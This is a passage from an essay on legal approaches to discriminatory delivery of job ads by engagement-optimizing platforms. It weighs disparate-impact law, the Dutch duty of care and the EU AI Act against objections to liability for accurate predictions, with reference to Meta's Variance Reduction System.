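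Disparate impact and indirect discrimination law cover this case, because optimizing for engagement is a practice whose effects can be measured. But these laws are usually invoked only after people have missed the ads and somebody has paid for an audit. The Dutch duty of care addresses the company's failure to check how that optimization affected job ads, and the AI Act would require the check before launch. These two approaches fit the problem best but currently have the least force, since the Dutch decision isn't binding and the Act's duties haven't begun.

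### The case against liability for accurate predictions

If men really are more likely than women to click on the warehouse ad, a platform that shows it to more men has made no mistake. An employer can lawfully advertise in a trucking magazine whose readers are mostly men, and it may seem odd to penalize a platform because its software finds a similar audience more efficiently. The comparison isn't perfect, because a woman can buy the magazine but can't choose to see a Facebook ad that the software doesn't show her.

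Liability for effects may also push companies towards quotas. The Supreme Court warned of this in *Inclusive Communities*, where it required plaintiffs to show that a defendant's policy had caused the disparity, and the 2025 executive order includes a similar objection. The worry is plausible because the Variance Reduction System can withhold an ad from some people to meet a numerical target. Someone who thinks the law should protect individuals could reasonably object to that.

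A third objection is that companies don't know in advance what the law requires. No statute defines how large a gap in delivery is too large. Meta negotiated its thresholds of 5% and 10% with the government years after the original charge.

Predicting clicks accurately may still not be a sufficient defence, since the diploma rule in *Griggs* failed because it lacked a link to the work. But a platform isn't doing the hiring, and it could probably show that predicting clicks serves its legitimate interest in selling ads that get responses. A court would then have to decide whether a less harmful method would serve that interest nearly as well. It might accept Meta's own correction, or a budget split between groups, as a workable alternative, or decide that either would cost advertisers too much.

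These objections have less force against a duty to check who sees the ads. Monitoring doesn't dictate how many men and women must see an ad, and it warns a company before anyone asks for damages. The duty also covers a company whose predictions are entirely accurate, because the failure is not finding out who wasn't seeing the ads. The difficulty returns once the company finds a gap, because the Dutch Institute expects it to take "neutralising" measures and someone has to decide how much of the gap those measures must remove.
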